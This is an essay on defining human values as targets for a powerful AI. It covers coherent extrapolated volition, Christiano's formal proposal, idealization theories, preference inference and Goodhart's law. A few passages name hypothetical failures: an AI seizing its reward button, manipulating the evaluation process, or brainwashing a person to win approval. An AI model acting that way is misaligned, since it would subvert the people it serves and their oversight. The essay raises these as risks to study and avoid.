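Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a similar procedure as the goal for a superintelligent AI. He argued against giving the AI a short list of moral principles, because human psychology contains hundreds of drives and a system that followed ten rules might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. The programmers could also be wrong about morality, and a fixed list would preserve their mistakes. Many Americans in 1800 thought slavery was normal, and people today may be doing something that their descendants will find just as appalling.

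Yudkowsky illustrates his alternative with Fred, a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that it is in box B. Handing Fred box A would respect his decision but not his "volition", Yudkowsky's word for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Helping Fred requires starting from his present mind and predicting how it would change. In the box example this means correcting one belief, but if Fred is a hunter-gatherer and the question is how to design a superintelligent AI, it means predicting the result of years of education.

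Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is roughly what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. Yudkowsky illustrates the last condition with Fred, who decides to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred would be horrified by the plan once his hatred faded, his extrapolated volition doesn't include killing Steve. CEV includes the condition about growing up together because people develop their moral views partly by arguing with one another, and predicting what each person would conclude alone would leave this out.

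Yudkowsky names three things that can make a volition a poor guide. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. "Spread" is how unpredictable it is, and "muddle" is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one but complain if they didn't. Krister Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, discusses a more serious case of muddle, in which someone will prefer to be single if they marry and married if they stay single, so neither choice satisfies the preferences they will have after making it.

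The word "coherent" limits the AI to acting where people's volitions agree, without assuming that they will. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to become paperclips while disagreeing about pizza toppings. The AI would act only on the agreement about paperclips. Yudkowsky would consider how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. He also wanted distant volitions to count for more as warnings than as instructions. If our incomprehensible future selves would probably treasure cheesecake, that is a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but a poor reason to make everyone eat them.

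Before finishing the document, Yudkowsky decided that these rules about influence belonged to a possible future society and not to the AI's starting procedure. A starting procedure that required compromise might make the programmers' early mistakes too hard to undo. He wanted people's extrapolated wishes to be able to replace the whole procedure, including CEV itself. He accepted that the programmers would still need a well-defined version to begin with, but he did not supply one. In his description of the central step, the AI takes its knowledge of Fred's brain and does "something complicated".

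Yudkowsky later used chess to explain what was missing, in the comments on *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*. A programmer can't use the advice that a chess computer should make wise, well-informed moves. But if a good move is defined as one that leads to a position the computer can recognize as a win, the programmer has something to approximate, even though no computer is fast enough to find perfect moves.

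### Christiano's formal version

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to write a definition that exact. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying an AI's goal by a procedure for finding it. Christiano's proposal was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

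The definition begins with a mathematical description of a particular person. Researchers would collect a great deal of data about the person's brain and behavior, and then consider every program that could have produced the same data. There are infinitely many, so the definition gives more weight to shorter ones. A program p that is ℓ(p) bits long gets weight

2^(−ℓ(p))

A program of 1,000 bits therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one of 1,010 bits. With enough data, most of the weight should fall on programs that respond as the person would, even in situations the researchers never recorded.

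The next part is an environment, also written as a program. It simulates a place where the person can think, with a computer of practically unlimited power. If H is the program for the person and E is the program for the environment, the two take turns:

aₜ = H(o₁, …, oₜ)
oₜ₊₁ = E(a₁, …, aₜ)

Here o stands for what the person sees and feels at each step, and a for what they do. The hypothetical person can study philosophy, run simulations, create copies of themselves to argue with, or build a whole society of advisors. They can take millions of years. When they are satisfied, they submit an evaluation, which becomes the AI's utility function. Christiano puts the idea more compactly in *Indirect decision theory*, where U(w) is how good he would judge the world w to be after idealized reflection.

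No physical computer could run this process, but the AI only has to reason about what the result would be, as a mathematician can reason about a number without calculating all its digits. For example, the AI could be almost certain that the person would not approve of killing everyone. A rough estimate would rule out many disasters, and the AI would have a reason to improve it, because a better estimate would help it achieve its goal.

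The proposal should withstand strong optimization because the AI cannot tamper with the standard it is trying to meet. An AI that gets a reward whenever someone presses a button can seize the button, and one that tries to satisfy people's current desires can change those desires. But U follows from a record made in the past and two mathematical rules, so nothing the AI does to the living person can alter it. The hypothetical person can also think for as long as necessary about any strange outcome the AI might discover, whereas the Soviet planners who rewarded their factory for the number of nails had no chance to imagine a warehouse full of tiny ones and reconsider.

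The proposal could still fail in several ways. The simulated environment is very different from the conditions in which researchers collected the data, so a program could match the data perfectly and behave differently in the simulation. This would be an extremal Goodhart failure inside the definition. The person could also go mad, or use the computer to search for the most convincing moral argument and find one that would convince them whether or not it was any good. In that case the hypothetical person would be applying the optimization pressure, and the AI would faithfully carry out the result.

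Another worry is that the hypothetical person might simulate the AI to see what it is doing before submitting an evaluation. The AI's choices would then affect the evaluation, and it might choose its actions so that the person would submit a goal that is easy to achieve. A designer could prevent this by making sure the hypothetical process never consults the AI. But the person would then have to judge outcomes without examining one of their main causes, and it isn't obvious how to stop someone with an unlimited computer from simulating the AI.

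### Whether one person can compare every life

The ideal self in these theories has to compare the different lives a person could lead. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that this is unworkable, because some experiences can be understood only by having them, and having them can prevent someone from understanding others. For example, an ideal self could not learn what each of a person's possible first kisses would be like, because after trying one it would no longer be someone who had never kissed anyone. Connie Rosati (1995) similarly argued that the traits that let a person appreciate one life may make them unable to appreciate another, so there may be no single point of view from which to judge both.

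Sobel considered giving the ideal self amnesia after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. But a quiet year on a farm might seem rich to someone who has known nothing else and dull to someone who also remembers a thousand more exciting years. The sudden return of so many memories might also drive the ideal self insane. Even a sane one might see the actual person's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and advise that the person would be better off dead. And since people change, someone's ideal self at twenty may give different advice from their ideal self at sixty.

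The writer Gwern summarized Sobel's argument in *Against utilitarianism*. One reader objected that it had to be wrong, because if Alice spends a day reading a good book while angry baboons beat up Bob, Alice clearly has the better day. Gwern replied that a program consisting of the single command "halt" will clearly stop, but this doesn't refute Alan Turing's proof that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Both points seem right. Sobel's argument doesn't show that we can never compare lives, but a definition of human values for a powerful optimizer has to handle lives that are much harder to compare than Alice's and Bob's.

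Gwern objected that Sobel requires an ideal self that never makes mistakes, a standard that no moral theory could meet. Another reader compared the value of a life to baldness. A good definition of "bald" shouldn't draw a sharp line between two heads that differ by one hair, and a good account of well-being might likewise leave some pairs of lives unranked. The comparison is a reasonable philosophical defense of the theory, but an optimizer may still have to choose between two lives that the theory doesn't rank.

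Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest replacing the single ideal self with a parliament, an idea they take from Bostrom. Many versions of the person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, would vote and trade. No version would need amnesia, and the votes would combine the advice of the twenty-year-old and the sixty-year-old. But no version could compare every life. And if most possible lives would drive the person mad, a randomly chosen parliament might be mostly mad. A commenter also asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within one person when few people think voting determines what is best for a group.

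Muehlhauser and crazy88 answer some of these worries by distinguishing CEV from the philosophers' theories. Railton was trying to define a person's good, so his theory has to give the correct answer in every case. CEV only has to help an AI estimate what people value, and a parliament could do that despite some errors. This makes CEV easier to defend as an engineering plan, but it gives up the claim to have defined human values, because someone still has to say what is being estimated.

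In the comments on *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*, Yudkowsky replies to Sobel that the version of a person who has lived a life isn't always the best judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was wonderful, but he doesn't want that opinion to count as a reason to give him any. He would rather use his current values to judge the experiences his future selves might have. He also thinks that the ideal self would recommend death only because people tend to feel losses about twice as strongly as gains, and that a good procedure would remove this inconsistency. But many people would say they really do care more about keeping what they have, so removing that tendency might change their values.

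### Why better-informed desires should count for more

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) questions whether these theories have any reason to improve on people's actual desires. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains and answers the challenge. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to put a new battery in their watch, because a working watch is more likely to show the actual time. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, a new battery couldn't make the watch more accurate. Similarly, if desires make things valuable, an informed desire can't be closer to some independent truth about value than an ignorant one. Enoch suspects that philosophers add idealization because theories based on actual desires give implausible answers.

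Sobel had criticized full-information theories fifteen years earlier, but he thinks they have a good answer to Enoch. The answer is that someone who wants a thing because they have a false idea of it doesn't, in a sense, want the thing itself. Sobel compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers might ask the person to rinse their mouth before each flavor, so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. They only want the person to respond to what each ice cream really tastes like, and they don't need to know which flavor will win or believe that one is objectively best. Sobel adds that nobody who wanted to rig the answer would choose a procedure whose results are so hard to predict.

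This answers Enoch about information, but most versions of idealization do more than inform people. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) lists eight cases that make idealization attractive, and only one is a simple factual mistake, in which a man wants his puppy to be happy without knowing that it is an unconscious robot. In another, a woman supports a cause because she wants to impress a friend, and would reject her own enthusiasm if she realized this. In a third, Giovanni has three moral beliefs that can't all be true. He could learn every relevant fact and still have to decide which belief to give up.

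Carlsmith suggests that idealization seems more straightforward than it is because people think of cases like the robot puppy. If a robot's code contained the goal "maximize paperclips", we could give the robot more information and check that its goal stayed the same. Humans have no such line of code. When reflection changes what someone wants, we can't judge whether it went well by comparing the new desires with a separate record of the person's values, because on this view those values are whatever the right kind of reflection produces.

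### Two orders of reflection

Full information could change a person beyond recognition. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself who has a brain the size of a galaxy and wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors. This being can't explain the appeal, except to say that it is a bit like happiness. It warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doesn't know whether the being has understood something he can't or has become an alien with no authority over him.

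In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Yonatan Shemmer (2011) argues that an informed self could reasonably want someone to have a desire only if that person could acquire it rationally, which depends on what the informed self could reliably convey. This limit would favor the puppies, since nobody can convey the appeal of the mirrors. But it would also make a person's good depend partly on how well their ideal self can explain things.

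Even ordinary information can change people's values in ways that are hard to classify. Suppose that a novel containing no false statements or logical errors regularly turns altruists into egoists. Before reading it, an altruist might call its effect brainwashing, but afterwards they will call it a revelation. Carlsmith doubts that idealization always gives us a way to distinguish the two, and worries that reading the same books in a different order could lead to different values.

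Giovanni's problem shows how this could happen. He believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. Suppose that Nora has the same three beliefs. She is certain about the drowning child and gives 6 points of confidence to each of the other two beliefs.

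Nora hears two arguments, each of which adds 2 points to one of these beliefs. In one, she imagines watching the distant child over a video link, with a button that would send the money. This supports her belief that the cases are alike. The other is that if she must always help distant children, she will have to give away nearly everything she owns. This supports her belief that buying the suit is fine. After each argument she keeps whichever belief has more points. When she first settles on a belief, it gains another 3 points, because she forms other opinions and habits that depend on it.

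If Nora hears about the video link first, her belief that the cases are alike rises to 8. She gives up her belief that buying the suit is fine, and her belief that the cases are alike rises to 11. The argument about giving away her possessions then raises the belief she gave up to 8, which isn't enough to change her mind, so she concludes that she must help distant children. If she hears the arguments in the other order, her belief that buying the suit is fine reaches 11, her belief that the cases are alike reaches only 8, and she concludes that a distant child has a weaker claim on her.

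Both versions of Nora know the same facts, have heard the same arguments and have consistent beliefs, and each would say that her reflection had gone well. If we treat the 3 extra points as a bias and have her wait until she has heard everything before settling on a belief, both beliefs finish with 8 points and the procedure doesn't give her an answer. A rule for breaking ties would supply one, but the answer would then come from the rule, when it was supposed to come from her values.

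In Christiano's version, the difference might depend on which argument the simulated computer displays first. Each order would give an exact utility function, and a powerful AI maximizing one might devote vast resources to distant strangers that it would spend on Nora's family and friends if it maximized the other. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who doubts more generally that anyone can make morality precise, likewise claims that there is no canonical idealized self. Nora's case shows that consistency and full information aren't enough to identify the right procedure for her, but it doesn't prove Ngo's claim, since such a procedure might still exist.

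### Choosing the procedure

The facts might favor one procedure whatever the person wants. Carlsmith considers full information the most promising candidate, because someone who has it has nothing left to learn about the world. But many people who like idealization also believe that facts alone can't determine what anyone should want for its own sake. If a few facts can't settle Nora's conflict, it is hard to see why all of them would. Michael Smith defended a different view of how reason can criticize desires for things for their own sake in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, he says that his answer was wrong and proposes another based on what it is to be an agent.

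Another possibility is to choose the kind of reflection by people's present attitudes, so that Nora gets the kind she already trusts. But she may have no settled view about when to stop listening to arguments, and any view she does have could be mistaken. Some people would choose to settle their beliefs early and never learn anything that might disturb them. Carlsmith also asks why a wish about one's own desires should always override those desires. Fred wishes he didn't hate Steve, and most of us readily side with the wish, but the wish and the hatred are both just attitudes that Fred has.

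It is circular to say that Nora should use the procedure she would choose after ideal reflection. A procedure can also produce someone who approves of it without being the right one. For example, a person brainwashed into wanting only paperclips may be very grateful for the brainwashing. Adding more checks doesn't settle the matter, because even if ten copies of Carlsmith spent a thousand years approving each step of his reasoning, he could still wonder what a hundred copies would have said.

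Yudkowsky accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standards. He didn't mind which one people got as long as they ended up in "a Nice Place to Live". This is sensible for someone who has to build something, but it relies on present-day judgments about which places are nice. We would have to use those judgments to rule out some procedures before we could use any procedure to find out what we value.

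Reasonable procedures might still agree on a great deal. Carlsmith expects hardly any of his possible ideal selves would want to maximize helium or eat as many bricks as possible. If so, doing those things would be a mistake for him even if his ideal selves disagreed about much else. For this reason, he thinks idealizers can tolerate a lot of indeterminacy, just as people can be bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes.

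One could argue that it is always rational to bet that all good reflection procedures lead to the same values. If they do, someone who ignores them will miss those values. If they don't, no outcome is more correct than another, so there is nothing to lose by betting. A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that this is true only for people who don't yet have firm convictions. Someone who already cares deeply about something could lose it by deferring to a procedure that leads to different values.

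Carlsmith prefers to treat ideal selves as advisors whom he may ignore. Even if every procedure led to the same version of him, he thinks he could reject that version's values, and that deciding whom to listen to is partly a way of creating his own. A person can live like this, but the designers of an AI with Christiano's utility function must decide in advance whose brain to record, when to record it, what the simulated environment contains and when the reflection ends. Those choices determine what the AI should maximize, and the mathematics doesn't favor any particular way of making them. Nora could tell the designers which choices she prefers, but she might change her mind about how to reflect, too.

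## The view that no single set of values can be read off a person

Wentworth and Lorell look for a person's values in the person's rewards, and Christiano looks for them in the conclusions of a simulated copy of the person. Both assume that enough facts about someone determine what that person values. Some researchers doubt this. They argue that working out what a person wants requires first choosing a model of the person, including which of their actions were mistakes, and that very different models can fit the same facts equally well.

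### One record of behavior, four sets of wants

In inverse reinforcement learning, an AI infers a reward function from a person's behavior. The function scores how much the person wants each action in each situation. Most methods assume that people choose the best action apart from random slips. But people also repeat the same mistakes, so the AI has to infer how they plan as well as what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that behavior alone can't determine both.

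They use the word "policy", written π, for the complete list of what a person would do in every situation. The planner, p, covers everything that turns wants into actions, including reasoning, bias and forgetfulness. A planner and a reward function R fit the person if

p(R) = π

The AI in their proof already knows π perfectly, so it has nothing to gain from watching for longer.

Suppose Ines takes an umbrella when it rains, except on Mondays, when she is in a hurry. On dry days she leaves it at home. The table gives four interpretations of her behavior. In each pair, the first number is her reward for taking the umbrella and the second is her reward for leaving it.

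| Interpretation | Rainy Tuesday | Rainy Monday | Dry day | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Picks the higher number, but forgets the umbrella on Mondays |
| Rational | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Picks the higher number |
| Exact opposite | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | Picks the lower number |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Takes the umbrella on rainy days other than Mondays, whatever the numbers |

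All four interpretations predict exactly what Ines does. The rational interpretation allows for no mistakes, so it must treat her forgetfulness as a wish to get wet on Mondays. In the opposite interpretation, her wants are the reverse of those in the rational one, and she always picks what she wants least. In the indifferent interpretation, she wants nothing and acts from habit. An AI that tried to give Ines what she wants would behave differently depending on which interpretation it believed. With the sensible interpretation, it would remind her about the umbrella on Mondays. With the rational one, it would stop others from reminding her, and with the opposite one, it would hide the umbrella on rainy Tuesdays.

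Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behavior, because a planner can ignore the reward and output that behavior regardless.

They also use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly an AI could do if it can't rule out any reward function. Suppose the AI's possible plans score between −10 and 10 under a reward function R, and it follows one that scores 4. If R is correct, the AI falls 6 points short of the best plan. If the person's real reward function is −R, the same plan scores −4 and the best plan scores 10, so the AI falls 14 short. The two shortfalls add up to 20 whatever plan the AI follows, so at least one of them must be 10 or more, which is half the largest possible shortfall.

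### Why simplicity doesn't settle the matter

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. For example, they prefer general relativity to a theory in which angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. One might hope that the sensible interpretation of Ines is also the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates something.

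Suppose the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits Ines takes a million bits to write down. An instruction of perhaps 100 bits applies the planner to the reward function and produces her policy. Another 100 bits could turn the policy into a version of the rational interpretation, by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. This interpretation therefore needs at most 1,000,200 bits. Similar steps produce the opposite and indifferent interpretations, so all three are almost as simple as the simplest pair.

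The sensible interpretation, with planner p and reward function R, also has an opposite. The planner −p responds to any reward function as p would respond to its negative. So −p with −R produces the same behavior as p with R, and describing it takes only two more minus signs.

A near tie in length doesn't have to mislead an AI that prefers shorter descriptions. Under the weighting in Christiano's proposal, a description that is ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. One critic similarly argued that a search for the shortest theory won't settle on that theory with a pointless twist added. The more serious danger is that the sensible interpretation might be much longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, but their arguments are informal.

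Armstrong and Mindermann argue that human irrationality takes a lot of detail to describe. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible interpretation has to specify the size of every such bias. They also argue that people don't agree on what counts as a bias. Researchers found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and that some participants in a study of risky choices changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have tried and failed for thousands of years to find a simple theory of human rationality.

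The same critic replied that these arguments show only that the sensible interpretation is complicated. Human behavior is complicated too, and its shortest description might combine people's real wants with the way they really plan. Each degenerate interpretation is built from the policy, so it would then contain the sensible one, and an AI looking for the shortest description would find the sensible one first. Armstrong answered that a sensible interpretation also specifies how far each action falls short of the best one, which is always zero in the rational and indifferent interpretations. This extra information should take extra bits unless it can be derived from the policy in a simple way, and nobody has found one.

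Neither of them has a proof. But the critic also doubted that simplicity would be enough, because the shortest description of a human brain will probably have many parts, and people would have to argue about which ones count as wants. This seems likely, and they couldn't use simplicity to settle the argument.

The critic also thought that the argument proved too much. Someone could "explain" the whole history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a law that lists everything that happens, yet physicists still separate laws from initial conditions. Armstrong replied that physicists are mainly trying to predict events, which corresponds to learning π. Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* argues that anyone who believed in the angels could make the same predictions as everyone else, so the mistake would be harmless, whereas two interpretations of Ines can make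 identical predictions but recommend doing different things for her. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* contrasts Armstrong's approach with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's, which treats things as if they had beliefs and desires in order to predict them. Armstrong wants to know people's preferences in order to satisfy them, and an interpretation that is good for prediction may be useless for this.

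The theorem also applies only to programming languages that can express steps like the ones above briefly, since someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the sensible interpretation of Ines. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the result to measures that also count a program's running time. But the AI researcher Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, notes that the proof doesn't clearly cover the other methods that machine learning uses to favor simple models. He regards the proof as suggestive evidence that those methods would fail too.

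### Looking inside the head

The theorem treats a person as a list of actions, so a natural reply is that brain data could rule out the absurd interpretations. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where internal evidence helps. Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only with the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in the hand. She may want his money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and believe from his confidence that he has the tens. Her action alone doesn't show whether she wants to win or lose.

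If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if the parts of the program labeled "cards" and "Bob's behavior" really represented those things. Neurons don't have labels. Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent: what it does, how it is wired internally, and which parts of the wiring are beliefs, preferences and so on. He thinks simplicity is a good guide from behavior to wiring but a bad one from wiring to labels. The simplest labeling may put nearly the whole brain under "choosing actions" and leave almost nothing under "preferences", which is the indifferent interpretation again.

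*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes a machine whose wiring we know completely. It presses button 0 until an outsider presses a third button, X, and then it presses button 1. Each further press of X makes it switch again. Perhaps the machine wants to press button 0, and X interferes with its mind. Perhaps it always wanted to press button 1, and X frees it from some constraint. Perhaps X changes which button it enjoys pressing. Nothing more we could learn about the machine would decide between these interpretations. A person is far more complicated, and a commenter thought the example left out the information that would settle the question. If pressing X reduced the machine's evolutionary fitness, the commenter argued, we would have grounds for calling the effect damage.

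Evolution makes some interpretations of people more plausible than others, since natural selection would be unlikely to produce an animal that wanted to avoid food but ate because it always chose badly. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human goals are not the same as what natural selection favors. Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, has argued that we can infer what we want from our origins only if we already know what evolved creatures tend to want, and that we learned this by interpreting other creatures.

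Brain data could also produce too many candidates for a person's values. Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, observes that people value things in several ways. They have various kinds of desires and preferences, and if their brains use reinforcement learning, they have reward functions as well. A perfect brain scan might find all of these but wouldn't show which to call the person's values.

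### How many assumptions are enough

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to humans too, people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation and simplicity alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and suggest looking for a minimal set to give an AI.

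A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* thought such assumptions were easy to find. That morning he had picked up a knife and could have made a sandwich or stabbed himself, and he made a sandwich. If we assume that he wanted the sandwich more, this one case rules out both the opposite interpretation and the indifferent one. Armstrong replied that it is easy to reject any one interpretation, but that a vast number remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and that ruling them all out would amount to writing down the right one by hand. The commenter answered that his test had eliminated a large share of the possibilities, and asked why a few more like it wouldn't be good enough.

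The commenter has a point about numbers, since forty tests would reduce a trillion interpretations to about one if each test eliminated half of those remaining. But tests from ordinary life won't keep halving the number, because many interpretations agree about everyday choices such as sandwiches and differ only about situations nobody has been in. A powerful optimizer is likely to create such situations. Shah also warned that plausible assumptions can be wrong. Suppose we tell an AI that people are better than chance at getting what they want. If human activity is making a dystopia more likely than random behavior would, the AI might conclude that people want the dystopia.

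*Learning human preferences* suggests some assumptions that would be harder to misapply, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few of these would be enough for an AI to work out the rest of human psychology. In his pessimistic one, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even a long list of examples wouldn't separate them. He doesn't claim to know which scenario is right, which is an empirical question.

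Armstrong's own plan starts with small preferences, which Steiner's *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes as simple judgments that A is better than B, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. The AI would sort them by level, with preferences about other preferences higher up, and combine them from the top down into one utility function. Armstrong regards this as closer to defining a person's values than to discovering them.

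### Goodhart's law without true values

Steiner goes further than Armstrong and tries to do without the idea of a correct answer. His series of essays on Goodhart's law, which ends with *Goodhart: Endgame* (Steiner, 2021), uses "Absolute Goodhart" for the usual picture, in which people have true values, the AI has a proxy for them, and strong optimization makes the two diverge. On this picture even a very good proxy seems bound to fail, because the AI has to hit a tiny target that nobody can see.

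Steiner argues that no single set of values can be read off a person, because people are physical systems and getting values out of a physical system requires choices. Someone has to decide what counts as part of the person, what to do when the person says different things on different days, and how to extend their preferences to new circumstances. He compares this to approximating pi with a fraction. The number 3 is easy to remember, 22/7 is off by about 0.001, and 355/113 is off by less than a millionth. None of them is the true fraction for pi, and the best one to use depends on how much precision we need. He thinks describing a person's values involves an enormous number of such trade-offs.

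He suggests that we already use different models of ourselves without noticing. When he says he likes dancing, he thinks of his day as a series of activities, and when he says he likes the taste of sugar, he thinks about momentary sensations. Both statements are true, but an AI that considered only sensations might conclude that he should never go dancing, because he could stay home and eat sugar continuously.

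In what Steiner calls "Relative Goodhart", we can compare one model of a person's values only with other reasonable models. Problems arise when an AI brings about a situation that one model scores very highly and the others don't. Suppose an AI has ten models of what someone likes to eat. All ten give an ordinary dinner 7 out of 10. Nine of them give a strange new dish 2, and the tenth gives it 1,000. The strange dish averages 101.8, so an AI that chose by average score would serve it. If one of the models were true and the AI merely didn't know which, using the average would be reasonable. Steiner thinks none of them is uniquely true, so the AI is free to use a more cautious rule, such as comparing dishes by their lowest scores, and serve the ordinary dinner.

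This also explains what went wrong at the Soviet nail factory without assuming that the planners had exact true values. Steiner gives the example of trainers who gave dolphins a fish for each piece of trash they removed from a pool, but the dolphins tore the trash into smaller pieces. Any model useful for predicting the trainers will include a wish for a clean pool. When all reasonable models match in this way, Relative Goodhart leads to the same conclusion as Absolute Goodhart.

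A model can predict a person's behavior well and still misrepresent what they want. People could in principle make the exact movements that would lead to a cure for cancer, but their failure to do so doesn't mean they prefer cancer. The most detailed model might describe a person as a collection of atoms that "wants" to obey the laws of physics. Steiner's solution relies on people's preferences about how others should model them, which he calls meta-preferences. For example, many people don't want others to treat their addictions as their real values, and they want their conflicting desires balanced in a particular way. He thinks an AI should learn these preferences and use them to improve its models of people.

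But the AI needs some way to interpret people before it can learn their meta-preferences. *Goodhart: Endgame* accepts that this process is self-referential. Steiner also accepts that where the AI ends up depends on where it starts, and points out that even the decision to learn the values of humans, rather than those of the evolutionary process that made them, has to come from somewhere. This resembles Nora's difficulty, because two reasonable starting points could each lead to a result that approves of itself. It troubles Steiner less than it would someone who expects a unique answer, because he only wants the AI to end up somewhere in "the fuzzy blob of values that can be imputed to us".

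Steiner's most distinctive claim is that models of human preferences work only within a certain range of situations, much as Newton's laws work well at ordinary speeds and fail near the speed of light. In more extreme situations, the models give conflicting results. Steiner thinks we would find "the entire notion of human preferences breaking down" there, and that an AI should therefore avoid such situations. Someone who believes in true values may instead suspect that they include a wonderful world, which we could find if we knew which model to trust.

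Steiner wouldn't trust even his own judgment about situations chosen for their strangeness, and he would want an AI to examine such situations and stay away from them. Steven Byrnes, who criticized Wentworth's account of values, agreed that they are a serious problem. But he pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future will differ from the past and people want AI to invent new technologies. The AI then can't use caution to choose among them. Steiner says he has described how to think about the problem but hasn't solved it. One of the unsolved parts he lists is how an AI could compare preferences that belong to different models of the world.

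Another researcher questioned whether Goodhart's law is any less threatening if we stop assuming that people have true values. An argument that a task is impossible is stronger if it holds even under favorable conditions. The researcher argued that if proxies fail even when people have exact true values, the problem can only get harder, or at least different, when they don't. Steiner would have to reply that the target has become larger as well as vaguer. That is true if many of the reasonable models would accept the same outcomes, but he doesn't show that they would.

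### Simple and messy pointers

Steiner argues that people have to identify their own values through the effects those values have on behavior, because they can't simply refer to them as whatever is written down in a certain part of their minds. This brings back the question of how to model the behavior. Wentworth agrees that we can describe a physical system at many levels and find different goals at each, but denies that this makes "human values" ambiguous. Suppose he builds a robot and programs a utility function into it. An engineer studying its circuits might attribute some other goal to it, but when Wentworth mentions the utility function he programmed, it is clear which one he means. However, he can pick out that function because he wrote it, and a person's values have no author who could pick them out in the same way.

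Wentworth's other answer is that something complicated can have a simple pointer. The value of nails in a competitive market is one example, since economists have a precise mathematical theory of such markets. There might be an equally simple way to point an AI at human values, however complicated they are.

Steiner thinks the pointer is messy too. He regards some of his intuitions as his real values and others as biases, but sees no neat principle that separates them. He also argued that the market is reliable only in conditions close to today's, and would stop producing good nails if the factory owner were too clever, the buyers too irrational or technology too advanced. Wentworth replied that this shows an advantage of having a theory, which can be used to predict when the market will fail. He thought the line between values and biases looks messy only because nobody has found the right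 formulation yet. As a student he had believed that biology was inherently messy, but he later decided he had been wrong.

Wentworth and Steiner used data compression to state their disagreement more exactly. We might be able to compress a record of a billion bits to a hundred million. Perhaps a few short rules explain most of the record and the rest is noise. Perhaps there are a few simple rules, then some less simple ones, and so on indefinitely. Or perhaps most of the hundred million bits are one tangled program whose output would be quite different if a few bits changed. Wentworth expects structure plus noise, while Steiner thinks that real structure can be too complicated for people to use. Nobody knows which description fits human values.

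Byrnes sided with Steiner, for a reason that seems to answer Wentworth's market example directly. One can easily point to all of someone's present preferences by saying "Steve's preferences right now". But those preferences contradict one another and may involve things that don't exist, such as ghosts, so an AI can't simply carry them out. If it aims for whatever Steve will approve of afterward, it has a reason to brainwash him. Another participant suggested scoring each plan by the lower of Steve's approval now and his approval later, but conceded that a plan could look fine at first and still gradually turn him into someone else. The nail market avoids these problems because buyers already know what they want from a nail. The right pointer to human values depends on what people think an AI should do about their confusions, and Wentworth hasn't proposed one.

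### Whether there is a fact to find

Even if the evidence can't settle what a person values, there may still be a fact about it. Nobody will ever know whether it rained on the site of Paris on a particular day ten thousand years ago, but either it did or it didn't. The theorem concerns only behavior, and there is more to a person than behavior. On a rainy Monday, Ines may have intended to take her umbrella until a phone call distracted her. If so, the sensible interpretation is right and the rational one is wrong, even though both predict the same actions.

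Steiner's argument is harder to answer in this way, because he says that even the exact state of a brain leaves room for different interpretations. If he is right, there is no hidden evidence left to find. But a complete description of a brain doesn't define the word "want". A complete map of the Himalayas doesn't define "mountain" either, yet Everest is definitely a mountain. The assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think people share may be part of what "wanting" means. In that case, anyone who said that Ines wants to get wet would be saying something false and misusing the word.

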